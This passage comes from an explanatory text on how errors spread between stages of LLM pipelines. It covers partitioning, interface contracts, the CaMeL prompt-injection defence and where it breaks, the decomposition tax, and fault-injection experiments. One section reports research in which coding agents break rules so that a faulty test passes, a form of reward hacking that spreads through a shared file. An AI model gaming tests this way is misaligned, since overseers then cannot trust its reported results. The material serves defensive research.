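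Car makers combine several of these mechanisms under ISO 26262, the automotive standard, which uses the term *freedom from interference*. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) lists memory protection between partitions, a central watchdog that monitors the order and duration of tasks, and end-to-end protection of messages between control units. Having these mechanisms does not prove that they work on a particular machine. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing them, quotes official guidance that compliance with ARINC 653 alone doesn't assure robust partitioning.

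### A wrong value on a permitted channel

All of these mechanisms let through a wrong value of the right type that arrives on time through a permitted channel. Suppose the partition that reads the turbine's speed sensor uses the wrong conversion factor and reports 12 revolutions per minute when the true figure is 18. It writes only to its own memory, finishes within its window, uses only its own sensor, and sends one correctly formed message to the intended partition. The sender calculates the checksum from the wrong number, so the checksum confirms only that this number arrived intact, and the overspeed protection lets the turbine run.

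The partitioning has not failed by Rushby's criterion, because two separate computers would have passed on the same number. The remedy requires more information about the value, such as a second measurement. Perez and colleagues' controller reads the speed from two different kinds of source. The bare "weight 154" in the infusion pipeline passes between components in the same way, as did the diagnostic pattern on Ariane 5's databus.

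### Isolation between model calls

Each mechanism has a rough counterpart in a pipeline of model calls. The table uses the infusion pipeline for its examples.

| In a computer | Between model calls | A fault that it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Memory protection | A new context for each call, and separate working files | The reader gives one patient's weight to the next patient |
| Fixed time slots | Limits on the length and duration of each call | A stage keeps revising its answer and holds up every other order |
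| Exclusive access to a device | Separate tool permissions for each stage | The note reader sends a rate to the pump |
| Declared channels | Control software that passes on only named fields | A comment beside the figures changes what the next stage does |

Starting a model call with a new context can isolate it completely from the text of earlier calls. The calls still share the model's weights, but an ordinary call doesn't change those weights, so an error in one stage can't reach another through them. Shared weights can, however, make several stages fail from the same cause.

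Builders often give up this isolation for convenience. Suppose the infusion system handles a morning's orders in one long conversation to avoid repeating the instructions. The first note gives a weight of 154 lb and the second gives none. The model may fill the gap with the first patient's weight, which is still in its context. The redesigned pipeline's check that the reader's words occur in the note would catch this mistake, as long as the code searches only the second note. Starting a new call for each patient prevents the mistake by keeping the first patient's weight out of the context used for the second.

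Limits on length and time also provide real isolation if ordinary software enforces them. The software usually counts length in *tokens*, the short pieces in which a model reads and writes text. But cutting off a call can create a new fault. If a stage lists a patient's drugs one per line and reaches its limit after the third of five, the shortened list can still look complete. The control software should therefore treat any call that reaches its limit as failed, even if the output looks good. It should also reserve capacity for each stage, because suppliers commonly limit how much one account can use per minute, and a runaway stage could use up that allowance for all of them.

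A *tool* is a function that the software runs at the model's request, such as opening a file or sending a message. If the software refuses requests from the note reader to contact the pump, the note reader cannot set the rate, whatever text it produces. An instruction in the prompt not to contact the pump is much weaker, because it may make such requests rarer but doesn't block them.

Data and control are the hardest to separate. A conventional program keeps a reading and a mode flag in different fields and handles them with different code. A model receives its instructions and its data as text in the same context, so a remark such as "weight already converted" can act as a command to skip the conversion. Control software can reduce this risk by accepting only a number and a unit, but any field that allows free text leaves some risk.

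Working files need protection against reading as well as writing. Whatever a model reads enters its context and can affect its next output, so an agent can pick up an error from a file it cannot change. A builder who copies the minimum rule for aircraft software and blocks only writing does not prevent this.

### Coding agents with a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much can spread this way. Its 17 experiments included 20,111 *agents*, models that work through a task by calling tools. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write special code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the bad test, or stop and report the test. An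 agent cheated if it broke the rules to make the bad test pass.

By the standards of the previous sections, the agents were well separated. Each had a private copy of the task, five tools and a limit of 20 tool calls. But in the team experiments, the working directory also contained a file of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. The file usually labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Agents could open it with their ordinary file-reading tool.

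Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% broke the rule too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures come from live teams running one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and may overstate the effect of the record. Agents are probably more likely to cheat on some problems than others, and on those problems the record would contain more cheats even if reading it had no effect. Another experiment avoided this bias by controlling how many accepted cheats the record showed, and the effect was still large. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the same model, and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1.

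Exposure to teammates doesn't explain all the cheating. In the first round of the live teams, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone in an earlier experiment. Vaid traced this to one line in the team instructions stating that a submission counts as accepted once it passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that line, while team agents with an empty record and no such line cheated in 4 of 68. The first cheats therefore had a common cause, the builder's instructions, and cheating then spread through the shared file.

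Marking a cheat as bad gave only partial protection. Adding a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, a second model reviewed each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The cheating still spread because the rejected code stayed where the next agent could read it. Removing rejected work from the record seems the obvious remedy, but Vaid leaves it for future research.

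The experiments also give some direct evidence that a new context helps. Agents solved one problem with an accepted cheat in view, then a second with an empty record. When both problems were in one conversation, 70% of these agents cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents whose record had also been empty for the first. When a new agent took on the second problem with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap that could easily be chance with 168 agents in each group. Most of the effect therefore came from the message history, with little or none from the notes.

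Giving each agent less to read did not stop cheating from spreading. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of only six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, although the single-conversation experiment might suggest that the habit would persist.

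Much depends on how vulnerable the receiver is. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test all 84 times. A builder can't count on this, because the ranking of models may change with the task, and Vaid studied only programming problems with one faulty test.

A shared channel also has no effect unless agents use it. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes teams of three agents with a fourth, deviant member. Of the 420 agents, 332 read the deviant's message, but agents in only 9 of the 140 teams posted anything. The GPT agents never read the message, because they submitted their work as soon as their tests passed. Among DeepSeek agents whose teammates posted, 30 of the 46 who read a post cheated (65%), as did 15 of the 25 who read none (60%). These rates are too close to show that the agents influenced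 one another. The experiment could hardly have detected such an influence with so few agents posting, so it doesn't contradict Vaid's results.

### Looking for channels that nobody declared

A useful step in judging a pipeline is to list everything that more than one stage can read. Besides the intended messages, this may include a long-term memory that the software adds to every prompt, a log of earlier outputs, a shared folder, or the conversation history. Each may be there for a good reason. A log, for example, helps people find faults, but the stages themselves rarely need to read it.

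A pipeline's builder can test whether it meets Rushby's criterion. Each stage should receive only its declared messages, as it would if it ran on its own computer. The builder can put an invented word into one stage's working file, run the pipeline, and search everything that reaches the other stages, including the results of their file-reading tools. If the word turns up outside a declared message, the pipeline has a channel that the design doesn't show. Searching only the outputs would be less reliable. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, including those that had seen a teammate's cheat, so a search for copied text would have found nothing.

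## Deciding what may cross an interface

Partitioning lets any well-formed message through a permitted channel, even if its contents are wrong, so the builder must also decide what each message may contain. Allowing only a few precise fields keeps out many mistakes, but it can also keep out information the receiver needs.

### Interface contracts

An *interface contract* is a written statement of the assumptions that make up an interface, ideally in a form that software can check. The table lists its usual parts, with an example of each from the infusion pipeline.

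| Part | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The kind of value | The weight is a number |
| Unit | What the number measures | The weight is in kilograms or pounds |
| Range | The smallest and largest acceptable values | The rate is between 1 and 50 mL/h |
| Precondition | What must be true before a component runs | The solution's concentration is above zero |
| Postcondition | What must be true of its result | Working backwards from the rate gives the ordered dose |

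Several of these checks would miss the lost unit. When "154 lb" becomes "154", the pipeline sets the pump to 28.9 mL/h instead of 13.1, and a range check of 1 to 50 mL/h accepts both. The range must be wide enough to suit every patient. At the ordered dose, each kilogram of body weight adds 0.1875 mL/h, so the check accepts any weight from about 5 to 267 kg. It would catch a misplaced decimal point that turned 13.1 into 131, but not one that turned it into 1.3.

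The postcondition misses the fault for a different reason. It works backwards from the wrong rate using the same wrong weight as the calculation, so it gets 28.875 × 1,600 ÷ (60 × 154) = 5 µg/kg/min, the dose ordered in the note. To catch the mistake, it would need a weight from another source, such as the patient's record.

Requiring a unit can cause a new mistake. If the note gives no unit and the model must choose "kg" or "lb", it will probably guess, so the contract should also allow "not stated". *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, similarly tells the model that if the message format includes a failure value, it should return that value when it can't complete a step. *L3M* (2026), which uses a model to read bug reports, goes further. Ordinary software reduces the model's reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", and counts any other reply, failure or timeout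 as "unclear".

### Correct format, wrong value

Most model suppliers now offer *structured output*, which makes a model's reply fit a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields and their types. This makes the format of a message reliable but has much less effect on whether its values are right.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between fitting a schema and returning the right values in 21 models. Each model received a source text, a question and a schema, and had to return the matching values. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, fitted the schema 99.3% of the time but got only 79.8% of the individual values right. The highest accuracy any model reached was 83.0% on ordinary text and 23.7% on meeting transcripts, which were much longer.

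These figures probably overstate how many of the errors matter. The scoring required an exact match, so "United States" counted as wrong where the expected answer was "American", as did a correct list in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. They work for a company whose model is in the ranking. Still, a schema check would have accepted nearly all of the wrong values. *LLMStructBench* (2026) also reports a mismatch between valid structure and correct extraction.

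### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

An interface can guarantee more when it also limits what a message can influence. The best-known example for language models is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in 2025. They designed it to defend against *prompt injection*, in which a model follows an instruction that somebody has placed in a document it was only meant to read. The same structure also limits accidents, such as a model treating the remark "weight already converted" as a command.

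CaMeL builds on the earlier *dual LLM pattern*, described in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). One model chooses the actions and never reads untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but can't use tools. The first model refers to the second's results by name, without seeing their values, and ordinary software fills in a value when an action needs it.

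CaMeL has four main parts:

- The *privileged model* sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program to do the job. It doesn't see any document or tool result.
- The *quarantined model* reads the untrusted material and returns values to the program.
- The *interpreter* is ordinary software that runs the program. It attaches a tag to each value to record where it came from and who may see it, and passes the tags on to anything computed from that value.
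- *Security policies* are rules that the interpreter applies before each tool call. A policy can, for example, block an email that contains private data if the recipient has no right to see it.

For the infusion task, the privileged model would write a program that gets the dose, weight and concentration from the quarantined model, converts the units, calculates the rate and sets the pump. A policy might block any rate that depends on a document other than this patient's note.

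*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee *control-flow integrity*. It requires the sequence of tool calls to follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can decide which branch of the plan the program takes, but cannot add a branch. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), when the plan is fixed, untrusted content can affect a run only through the values the plan computes with. The remark "weight already converted" therefore can't remove the conversion step or add a second command to the pump, but it might still lead the quarantined model to return "154 kg", which the program would use.

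### The cost of fixing the plan in advance

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL affects task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. They excluded tasks that nobody could complete as written, which left 112. The table gives the share of tasks completed with and without CaMeL in every agent.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Points lost |
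|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 20.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 21.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 43.8 |

The average loss is 21.6 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to lose less, although Claude Fable 5 lost slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to finish its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can make another call when a result is unexpected, whereas CaMeL can only follow branches already in its program. *Twin Agent* (2026) makes a similar point about software engineering, where an agent has to inspect feedback and revise its approach many times. The privileged model also needs the format of each tool's result in advance, so CaMeL doesn't work well until somebody has written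 that part of the interface contract. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the result format to every tool.

These tests ran without security policies, which can lower the success rate much more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning them on halved CaMeL's success rate on a set of banking tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and reports that this version uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. FIDES, a related design extended in the same way, used 29.6 times as many because it calls the planner again with the full history at every step.

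### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it does not automatically extend to several. If one CaMeL agent retrieves a document and writes part of it into a request to another, the receiving agent treats the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. Its privileged model then reads text that CaMeL was supposed to keep from it, even though each agent has followed its own rules.

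Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving privileged model can refer to the values without reading them. In tests with prompt injections, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The extra separation lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

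The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking every influence on a value. Garby and colleagues point out that no theorem proves CaMeL's tracking complete, and that it misses a case. If a program changes a variable only when some condition holds, then an unchanged variable also reveals something about the condition, but the interpreter doesn't tag the variable in that case. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* says that CaMeL has a strict mode meant to close this gap. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that its tracking has no such gap.

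Even perfect tracking would not catch ordinary wrong values. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a common kind on AssetOpsBench, which they call *unchecked scope substitution*. An agent can't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returns data for a nearby machine or period. The calling program was written before this reply existed, and it continues as if the data matched its request. A contract could catch this if every reply had to include the machine and dates it covers, and the caller compared them with its request.

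A model's judgements are harder to protect. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that untrusted data can distort a decision without the model treating any of it as a command. For instance, a product description can make a model rank a poor product first, and the program receives that ranking as a valid value.

### Allowing only numbers and fixed choices

A less rigid design lets the model in charge read some of the results, as long as they can't contain free text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. In one example, a quarantined model converts each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10 for a shopping agent that never reads the review itself. One score measures how strongly the review supports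 the product, and the other measures its relevance.

The agents completed about as many shopping and meeting-scheduling tasks with this restriction (22.4% and 91.0%) as without it (21.8% and 90.0%), but their success in fixing software bugs fell from 68.3% to 45.0%. The quarantined model could pass on the category of the bug, the size of the likely repair, and the files and line numbers that looked suspicious, but not the bug report's explanation of what was going wrong. Jacob and colleagues plausibly attribute the loss to this missing context. However, the restricted agent also had extra stages for proposing and selecting a repair plan, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the narrower message.

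### Measuring the cost of a narrow message

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, a paper from September 2026, isolated that effect. They ran pipelines of model calls in two versions with the same model, stages, instructions and limit on output length. One version was a strict pipeline. In the other, the full version, each stage also saw the original problem, which is called *re-grounding*. They define the *decomposition tax* as

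tax = accuracy of the full version − accuracy of the strict version

Nobody put any faults into the messages, so the tax measures what an interface costs when it works as designed.

The main pipeline had four stages and closely resembled the original infusion pipeline. Its first stage listed the quantities and the question, and its second wrote the arithmetic expressions. Bu and colleagues tested 21 models with published weights on two mathematics benchmarks. They used 200 school-style word problems with awkward numbers from GSM-Hard and 200 competition problems from MATH-500.

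The largest tax was on MATH-500, with Google's gemma-3-12B. The strict pipeline solved 15.0% of the problems and the full pipeline 55.5%, a tax of 40.5 points. A single call that received the whole problem solved 79.5%. Dividing the task lowered this model's score by 64.5 points, and re-grounding recovered 63% of that loss.

The tax was smaller for other models, but most had one. With the four-stage pipeline, 17 of 20 models showed a clear tax on MATH-500 and 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard. Across all the main pipelines, 70 of 118 comparisons remained significant after a standard correction for running many tests, and 54 after a stricter one.

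The full version also gives the model more text to process, and the extra length alone might help. Bu and colleagues tested this on GSM-Hard with a placebo, giving each stage a copy of the problem in which blanks replaced every word, or all but one. The placebo used at least 60% of the extra tokens, but accuracy on the three models tested was 0.5 to 1.0 points lower than in the strict version. Showing half of the real problem recovered almost none of the tax, and showing three quarters recovered 15% to 40%. This is good evidence that the missing content causes the tax. However, Bu and colleagues did not run the placebo on MATH-500, where the tax was largest, or test a strict pipeline that could use the same number of extra tokens for something useful, such as a second attempt.

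### Keeping the relationships

Much of the tax depended on what the sending stage had to write. Bu and colleagues varied whether one stage's instruction asked for only the numerical quantities and the question or also for "every relationship stated between them", and whether it asked for prose or a list. The table gives the resulting tax, in points, for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500 in a three-stage pipeline.

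| What the stage had to pass on | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Leaving out the relationships added 7.0 points when the stage wrote prose, and switching to a list added 2.5 when it kept them. Doing both added 32.0, far more than the 9.5 from adding the separate effects. An invented problem suggests why. Suppose Ann has three times as many marbles as Ben, and together they have 48. If a stage passes on only "3", "48" and the question of how many Ann has, it leaves out what the 3 means. The next stage might then divide 48 by 3 and answer 16 instead of 36. In prose, it is harder to mention the 3 without saying what it refers to.

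Asking for the relationships in a list lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. Asking for them in prose had a less consistent effect, which was close to zero for three of the four models on GSM-Hard.

The size of these effects also depends on wording. All four instructions in the table used mathematical terms such as "numerical quantities". When Bu and colleagues removed those terms, the tax for the short list fell 11.5 to 35.0 points on each of the seven models that had shown a tax. Many competition problems depend on an equation or a geometric condition, so the models may have taken "numerical quantities" literally and dropped everything else. But after rewording, the tax remained in a four-stage pipeline on four of five models, so the phrase can't fully explain the tax.

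### Which stage should see the problem again

Bu and colleagues tested which stage to re-ground when only one can be. In their pipeline, the first message restated the problem fully and the second condensed it. Re-grounding the stage that received the condensed message worked better than re-grounding the earlier stage that wrote it, on all seven models and both benchmarks. With gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding the receiver recovered 23.5 points, nearly as much as the 25.0 from re-grounding every stage. Compared with no repair, re-grounding the sender reduced accuracy on all seven models on that benchmark, including by 2.5 points for gemma-3-12B. This makes sense, because the sender still discards the information when it writes its message.

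When the loss came at the first interface instead, re-grounding either of the two stages after it helped about equally. Bu and colleagues had wrongly predicted that re-grounding the nearer stage would help more.

They also tried to predict which stage a condensed message would harm most. Their proposed rule was that it would harm a stage that may only write down an expression, but not one that may reason step by step. This is plausible because a stage that can reason might work out what the message left out. They fixed the predictions and the standard for rejecting the rule before running two new pipelines.

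The rule failed clearly, with three of its four decisive predictions wrong and the test of the fourth invalid. In one of the new pipelines, both kinds of stage received the same sort of condensed list, and re-grounding helped the reasoning stage more on all four models. For gemma-3-12B, it recovered 46.0 points at the reasoning stage and 9.0 at the other. Permission to reason lowered the total tax on most models in an earlier comparison, but a builder can't use it to tell which stage needs help. Bu and colleagues recommend measuring that by re-grounding one stage at a time. With 200 problems, a single comparison can detect a difference of roughly 5.5 points, so a small test set will reveal only a large tax.

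### How far the results apply

The models in this study had at most 24 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Newer models of that size still lost accuracy in the strict pipeline. Gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in a single call and 45.0% in the strict pipeline, with a tax of 37.0 points. The three newest models lost less on average than three older ones, but that doesn't show what would happen with a far more capable model.

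Bu and colleagues wrote the pipelines by hand, and both benchmarks are mathematical. Their only other usable results came from a task that involved manipulating letters. The tax was smaller there in all four comparisons, but these covered only two models. Bu and colleagues also cite a 2023 question-answering experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, in which a model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.8% when it answered parts of a question in separate contexts instead of one. That experiment also changed the number of calls, so the 3.8-point loss doesn't measure the effect of the interface alone. The direction of the effect probably carries over to other kinds of work, but the 40-point figure may well not.

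Even with every stage re-grounded, the four-stage pipeline scored 12.0 points below a single call on average and beat it in only 17 of 104 comparisons. Anyone who divides one of these mathematics tasks therefore needs a reason other than accuracy, such as keeping a tool away from the model that reads untrusted text.

### Choosing how much to send

A narrower message carries fewer kinds of error, but it also gives the receiver less information for detecting errors. The table compares three messages that the infusion system's note reader could send about a patient who weighed 162 lb at the last visit and 154 lb today.

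| Message | What can go wrong in it | What the receiver can notice |
|---|---|---|
| One weight with a unit | Wrong number, wrong unit, old weight | A missing unit or an impossible weight |
| Every weight in the note, with its unit and date | The same, or a wrong date | Also that one weight is out of date |
| The whole note | Also any remark that the receiver mistakes for an instruction | Also anything the reader would have left out |

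The middle option is probably best for this system. The dates are the relationships that Bu and colleagues found worth keeping, and they fit into fields that ordinary code can check. The code can then select the latest weight, which fixes a fault that the earlier redesign did not contain. Sending the whole note to the conversion routine would not help, because the routine can't interpret free text.

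The decision is harder when the receiver is a model and nobody can list in advance what it will need, as with the bug reports. The model should usually see the original material, especially if the message before it condenses that material. Since anything in the original can influence the model, it is reasonable to give that stage no tools and let only typed values out of it. This keeps free text away from the stage that acts.

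A receiver that sees the original can detect an error in a message, but it may still rely on the message over the original. Measuring how often it does so requires deliberately inserting faults into the messages.

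## Injecting faults to see how far they travel

Engineers measure how far an error spreads by deliberately putting one into a running system and watching the rest of it, a method called *fault injection*. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between agents, gives the usual reason: many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Network engineers, for example, can use NetEm to drop, delay, duplicate or corrupt real traffic on demand.

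### Error permeability

In *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software*, Hiller, Jhumka and Suri proposed *error permeability* as a simple measure of how errors spread through conventional software. It is the probability that an error appears at a module's output, given that there is an error at its input. A module with several inputs and outputs has a separate value for each input-output pair.

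Engineers can estimate the measure before they know how reliable the sensors are, because it doesn't depend on how often errors reach the input. However, it depends on the kind of error. In the infusion pipeline, the format stage rounds the rate to one decimal place. If the set-up stage uses 70 kg instead of the more exact 69.85 kg, the rate changes from 13.097 to 13.125 mL/h, and rounding removes the difference. If the set-up stage uses 154 kg, the format stage passes the error on.

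For a path through several modules, Hiller and colleagues multiply the values. Suppose three modules in a row have permeabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Of 1,000 errors at the first input, about 900 reach the first module's output, 720 reach the second's and 504 reach the third's:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

About half of the errors therefore get through. The multiplication assumes that each module receives the same sort of errors used to measure it. If the first module turned small errors into huge ones and the second rejected huge values, far fewer errors would get through.

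To estimate permeability, engineers record a run without injected errors, called the *golden run*. They then repeat the run with one error injected into one input, and count any difference from the golden run at the output as an error. If 800 of 1,000 injections change the output, the permeability is about 0.8. A value of 0 doesn't prove that the module is unharmed, because the error may still be in its internal state and not have reached an output yet.

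Hiller and colleagues tried this on the software of a system that stops aircraft on short runways and carriers by braking a cable. They flipped each of an input's 16 bits at ten different moments for each of 25 combinations of aircraft weight and speed, making 4,000 injections per input. An error in the rotation sensor's pulse count had an estimated probability of about 0.17 (0.480 × 0.477 × 0.884 × 0.860) of reaching the brake valve by the most direct route. The most permeable path, at 0.35, began inside the program, with the record of which checkpoint the aircraft had passed.

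These figures help decide where to put checks. Hiller and colleagues already had a very good detector for errors in the measured brake pressure, but none of their injected errors got through the module that produces that value, so they concluded that the detector wasn't worth installing. A weaker check on the target pressure would be more useful, because every path that carried errors to the valve passed through it. *On the Placement of Software Mechanisms for Detection of Data Errors*, a later comparison by the same three researchers, found that checks placed this way used less memory and running time than checks placed by experience. Their *EPIC* (2004) also identifies the signals in which an error does the most damage, since the errors that spread most easily aren't always the most harmful.

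### Comparing rates instead of runs

A golden run is less useful for language models, because two runs on the same input can differ without any fault. One may output "the patient weighs 70 kg" and the other "weight: 70 kg". Counting every difference as an error would make almost every run look faulty.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and saves matching records of the runs with and without the faults. People still have to compare the records themselves.

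Most experiments therefore use many problems and compare how often the pipeline's final answer is right with and without an injected fault. *Retention* is the accuracy with the fault divided by the accuracy without it. If a pipeline solves 80 of 100 problems normally and 40 with the fault, its retention is 0.5. Retention is similar to the permeability of the whole path, except that low retention corresponds to high permeability.

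### One wrong value in a four-stage pipeline

In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) injected a fault into a pipeline with the same stages as the original infusion pipeline: extract, set up, compute and format. They use *re-derivability* to mean how much of the information it needs a stage can work out again from the original problem. In a strict pipeline, the later stages can work out none of it.

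They ran four small models with published weights on the same 120 word problems from GSM-Hard. In every faulty run, they added a false intermediate step and a wrong answer to the first stage's output. They varied how many of the three later stages received the original problem, from none to all. They also ran each version without the fault for comparison. They turned off random choice in the models' output, but repeating the Qwen3-14B runs still changed up to 4 of the 120 results.

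The table gives accuracy without the fault, then accuracy with it, then retention in brackets. The second column gives the accuracy of a single call that receives the whole problem and no fault.

| Model | One call | Strict pipeline | All later stages re-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 56.7% → 20.8% (0.368) | 86.7% → 60.0% (0.692) |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | 69.2% → 20.0% (0.289) | 80.8% → 57.5% (0.711) |
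| Phi-4 | 77.5% | 83.3% → 19.2% (0.230) | 82.5% → 58.3% (0.707) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 20.0% → 13.3% (0.667) | 38.3% → 36.7% (0.957) |

On the first three models, the strict pipeline lost between 63% and 77% of its correct answers when the first message contained one wrong value. Re-grounding raised retention to about 0.7, below the target of 0.9 that Bu and colleagues had set. The fault still eliminated about 30% of the correct answers even when every later stage had access to the problem.

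Llama-3.1-8B has the highest retention, but this doesn't make it the most robust, because its strict pipeline was usually wrong even without the fault and so had little accuracy to lose. It solved only 24 problems without the fault and 16 with it, a difference that chance could explain.

The ratio of accuracy with a fault to accuracy without one is misleading if the two figures come from different pipelines. Dividing the re-grounded Qwen3-14B pipeline's accuracy under fault (60.0%) by the strict pipeline's accuracy without a fault (56.7%) gives 1.06, as if the fault had improved the system. Re-grounding repaired two separate problems, the damage from the fault and the decomposition tax. It raised this model's accuracy by 39.2 points with the fault and by 30.0 points without it, so most of the gain may come from removing the decomposition tax. On Phi-4, it raised accuracy by 39.2 points with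 the fault and lowered it by 0.8 points without it, so nearly all of the gain was recovery from the fault.

None of the pipelines reliably beat the single call. Without a fault, the strict version scored 12.5 to 31.7 points lower on three models and 5.8 points higher on Phi-4, though the Phi-4 difference could be chance. Bu and colleagues also tried a three-stage division (understand, solve, answer), which did about as well as one call on all four models without a fault. Under the fault, however, its strict version kept even less of its accuracy than the four-stage pipeline, with retention between 0.040 and 0.232.

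### Why seeing the problem helps

As in their work on the decomposition tax, Bu and colleagues used blanks to check whether the longer prompt explained the gain. They blanked out some or all of the problem's words. For Qwen3-14B, they divided each accuracy under fault by the accuracy of the fully re-grounded pipeline without a fault:

| Share of the problem's words visible | Ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.221 |
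| A quarter | 0.269 |
| Half | 0.433 |
| Three quarters | 0.558 |
| All | 0.692 |

The prompts were all nearly the same length. On Phi-4, accuracy was much lower with the fully blanked prompt than with the readable one, even though the blanked prompt was slightly longer. The other models showed the same trend, which is strong evidence that recovery depends on the content of the problem.

Most of the benefit came from re-grounding the stage that receives the faulty message directly. On Qwen3-14B, this raised accuracy under fault from 20.8% to 53.3% and used about 60 more tokens per problem than the baseline of about 920. Re-grounding the next stage as well added 6.7 percentage points, and re-grounding the last stage added nothing. The other models also gained most from the first re-grounded stage.

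Passing on more of the conversation does not replace re-grounding. When each stage received every earlier stage's output but not the original problem, Qwen3-14B's accuracy without a fault rose from 56.7% to 78.3%. With the fault, accuracy was still only about 22%, because the history contained the faulty message. Across the four models, retention with full history was between 0.212 and 0.277. Re-grounding every later stage as well raised retention to between 0.660 and 0.706.

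A stage that receives the original problem may still follow a wrong message. Bu and colleagues tested this in the fully re-grounded pipeline by replacing the faulty message with meaningless filler of the same length. Phi-4 solved 82.5% of the problems with the filler and only 58.3% with the faulty message, so the wrong value misled it on many problems it could otherwise solve. Qwen3-14B did worse with the filler (40.8%) than with the faulty message (60.0%), presumably because the rest of that message was still useful. The other two models showed no clear difference. A builder therefore can't assume that a stage will follow the original problem over a message that contradicts it, or that it will ignore the message.

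The results also show a limit of multiplying permeabilities. By that rule, a fault injected later should do at least as much damage, because fewer stages remain to stop it. When Bu and colleagues injected the fault at each of the four stages of the strict Qwen3-14B pipeline, accuracy was 20.8%, 20.0%, 32.5% and 1.7%. The result for the last stage fits the rule, because nothing comes after it, but a fault at the third did the least damage. They did not test these differences for significance, but the type of message at each interface seems to matter as well as the number of stages after it.

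### Inspectors with and without the problem

Many builders would add a reviewer to such a pipeline. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, reported that an *inspector*, an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages, recovered up to 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents made. The inspector could read the chat history, which, as Bu and colleagues point out, included the task. The experiment therefore couldn't separate the benefit of having an inspector from the benefit of showing an agent the problem again.

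Bu and colleagues separated them by testing one inspector that was given the original problem and one that wasn't. The table shows the strict pipeline's accuracy with the injected fault.

| Model | No inspector | Inspector without the problem | Inspector with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 20.8% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 77.5% |
| Phi-4 | 18.3% | 17.5% | 78.3% |
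| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 5.8% | 41.7% |

The inspector that was not given the problem had nothing to compare the messages with, and on both Qwen models it did not change whether any of the 120 answers was right.

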